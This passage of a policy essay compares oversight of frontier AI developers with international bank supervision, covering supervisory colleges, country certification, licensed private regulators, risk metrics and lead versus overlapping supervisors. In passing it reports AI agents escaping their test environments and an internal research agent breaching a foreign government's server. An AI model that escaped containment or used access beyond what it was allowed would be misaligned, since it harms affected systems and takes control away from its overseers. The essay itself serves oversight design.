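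Australia might not have been in the college. Membership of a bank's college depends on where the bank has offices, which had nothing to do with this breach. Nearly every country has systems worth attacking, so an AI college would have to offer almost all of them some form of membership. Bank colleges are divided into a core college and a wider one, and the same structure could work here, with a few authorities seeing the detailed evidence and many more receiving urgent warnings.

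The lead supervisor might also be reluctant to embarrass a domestic company, much as the Bank of England kept information about BCCI from the Federal Reserve. A safer rule would require the developer to notify the victim directly at the same time as its supervisor. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends formal reporting of AI-enabled attacks, with legal protection for developers that disclose them, so that defenders don't have to rely on one company's goodwill. That protection should let OpenAI report quickly without confessing to a crime, but it shouldn't let a developer that ignored repeated break-ins escape liability by reporting each one.

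### Certifying countries or licensing private regulators

Two older proposals are meant to avoid having every country inspect every developer. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries, not firms. It would check whether a country's AI rules meet a shared minimum and whether the country enforces them. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

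The plan can start before everyone agrees to it. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could write the first standards, and that the loss of trade would persuade others to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise makes access to chips the main incentive for joining an international regime, in which national authorities would approve large training runs and audit data centres.

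These incentives would work well on a small country that wanted to become a haven for unregulated AI, but much less well on the United States. Countries that refused to certify the United States would have to ban American AI, which would hurt them at least as much as the Americans. A customs officer would also struggle to tell whether an uncertified model had written the software in an imported car. The proposal leaves out military AI, so a government could exempt a sensitive project by giving it to the defence ministry.

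One of the plan's models is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which reviews countries' controls on money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of those with serious weaknesses. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) explains that a listed country has committed to fixing these weaknesses by agreed dates. This peer review has consequences, since banks are wary of dealing with listed countries. But countries can improve their laws faster than their enforcement. CoinGeek reports that, in FATF's assessment, 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations in place, while effectiveness was only 21%.

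Reviewers of AI supervisors could guard against this by testing them, for example by sending an authority a mock incident report in the middle of the night and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can act.

In the second proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), governments would license private companies to regulate AI, and developers would have to buy their services. Governments would set the required outcomes, and the companies would compete to develop better methods of achieving them. One company could hold licences in many countries, and governments could recognise tests it had done elsewhere. A developer might then go through one examination that counted in Brussels, Singapore and Washington, while each government kept its right to set its own goals.

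The proposal addresses the difficulty governments have in recruiting people who understand frontier models. But a government would still need enough expertise to tell a good private regulator from a bad one. It could count bad outcomes in areas such as bank fraud or hiring, but that wouldn't work for a catastrophe that may happen once or never, because there would be nothing to count before the catastrophe itself.

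The market would also be very small. A private regulator with four equal-paying developers as clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left, so it would have a strong reason not to be the strictest regulator. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions from Enron and collapsed with it. Governments could reduce the pressure by assigning regulators to developers or paying regulators from a common fund, but either would remove much of the competition that the proposal relies on. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the clients.

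### Where a frontier developer is unlike a bank

Thousands of banks are spread across nearly every country, while the leading AI developers are few and mostly American or Chinese. Both governments see AI as a contest, so each has reason to go easy on its own companies and to distrust the other's requests for inspection. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that rivals have accepted inspection before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at their missile sites after 1987. But checking that a company has no other copy of a model is harder than counting missiles. The two governments could start more modestly by warning each other of serious incidents. Both countries already belong to the FSB and the Basel Committee, and OpenAI has backed a US-led AI body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

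Close supervision is affordable because there are so few frontier developers. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* proposes supervisors who follow one company all the time and can demand nearly any document, as in finance and nuclear power. If six developers each needed a team of 40, they would need 240 supervisors in total, far fewer people than a large banking supervisor employs.

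Bank supervisors, unlike AI supervisors, also have a numerical threshold for acting. If a bank's capital falls below a set share of its risk-weighted assets, the supervisor has grounds to act before anyone has proved that a particular loan is bad. Mehta proposes three measures that would serve a similar purpose for AI. The main one, effective compute-at-risk, multiplies a model's training compute by scores for its autonomy and reach, each from 0 to 1. A model trained with 10^27 operations that scored 0.8 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach would have an effective compute-at-risk of 8 × 10^25. If the developer connected it to many more systems and its reach rose to 0.5, that figure would be five times as high. The developer would then have to add safeguards such as tighter network isolation or more independent audits.

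A second measure counts hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access to the model. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours by independent testers limited to the public interface count as 200, while 300 hours with full access count as 300. The third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure.

These measures are a sensible start, but they have weaknesses that capital doesn't. Autonomy and reach are relative to the leading models of the day, so a model's score can fall because a rival builds something more autonomous, whereas a bank's capital ratio doesn't improve when its competitors take more risk. An internal research agent like the one in the Medicare breach has few users and might have scored low on reach, even though it got into a foreign government's server. Partly for this reason, Mehta would set a minimum reach score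 for the most capable models. Most importantly, capital absorbs losses as well as measuring risk. Extra hours of testing can't cover the losses from a disaster, and as Mehta points out, AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can lend in an emergency.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would rather copy aircraft regulation, which relies on technical tests before a plane may carry passengers and needs no substitute for capital. That approach suits a model the developer is about to sell better than one it uses internally. Aviation regulators have also relied too much on manufacturers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose maker did much of its own safety checking before two crashes killed 346 people.

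AI also changes within weeks or months, faster than banking, so a college that met twice a year would often discuss models the developer had already replaced. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, along with a rule for which checks must be complete before the next step. That wouldn't slow anyone down by itself, but supervisors would know when they were falling behind.

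Finally, AI developers have good reasons to keep evidence secret. In November 2026 METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it thought publishing it could help other developers speed up. METR had seen that evidence, but a host supervisor with only the public version had to trust METR's estimate.

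Bank supervisors read banks' secrets in confidence. The EU's code already requires unredacted reports on models, so the same is possible for AI. But sharing secrets with more authorities makes a leak more likely, and GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* warns that hackers could target supervisors. If each authority had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one such leak among ten authorities would be nearly 10%. It would be safer for the lead supervisor to keep the most sensitive files and let a few colleagues from other countries read them on its premises.

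### One lead supervisor or several?

The case for overlap is that a second supervisor may catch what the first misses. Suppose one authority would find 60% of a developer's serious faults and another, working separately, would find 40%. Together they would find 76%, since only 24% would escape both.

That gain depends on the two authorities working independently. If both read the same report from the developer, the second may find almost nothing new. The gain also shrinks if the first authority relaxes because the second is there. If the first's success rate fell from 60% to 33%, the pair would do no better than the first had done alone. The Bank of England failed in a similar way when it relied on Luxembourg to supervise BCCI.

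A single lead authority has clearer responsibility, can act faster and spares the developer from answering the same questions repeatedly. But it can fail in ways that no other authority can correct. Switzerland's supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and had expressed concern for years. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

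A lead supervisor can also misuse its power. Mehta worries that a government could use safety reports to spy on a company's abilities, demand secret access to its models or punish a company that had fallen out of favour. His remedies include legal limits on how officials may use the reports, review by judges, and a rule that the scheme expires unless legislators renew it. Foreign supervisors who could examine the evidence themselves would be another check. They would notice if the home authority had quietly stopped enforcing its rules, as can happen after a change of government.

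Experience across the industry gives some support to overlapping supervision. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their test environments, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three similar incidents, then a fourth. Anthropic already had the records but apparently hadn't known they contained these incidents. A supervisor that oversees several developers could ask all of them the same question as soon as one finds a problem, without waiting for a public scandal.

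The best arrangement is probably for several countries to check a developer, but for only the home supervisor to be responsible for it. The home supervisor would have to decide whether the developer's internal safeguards are good enough, and explain itself to the college if it did nothing. Other members could run their own tests and restrict the developer's products in their own countries without asking permission. In the Medicare case, an American authority would have been answerable for OpenAI's poor monitoring of its agents, and Australia could have suspended government contracts with OpenAI until it was satisfied that the monitoring had improved.
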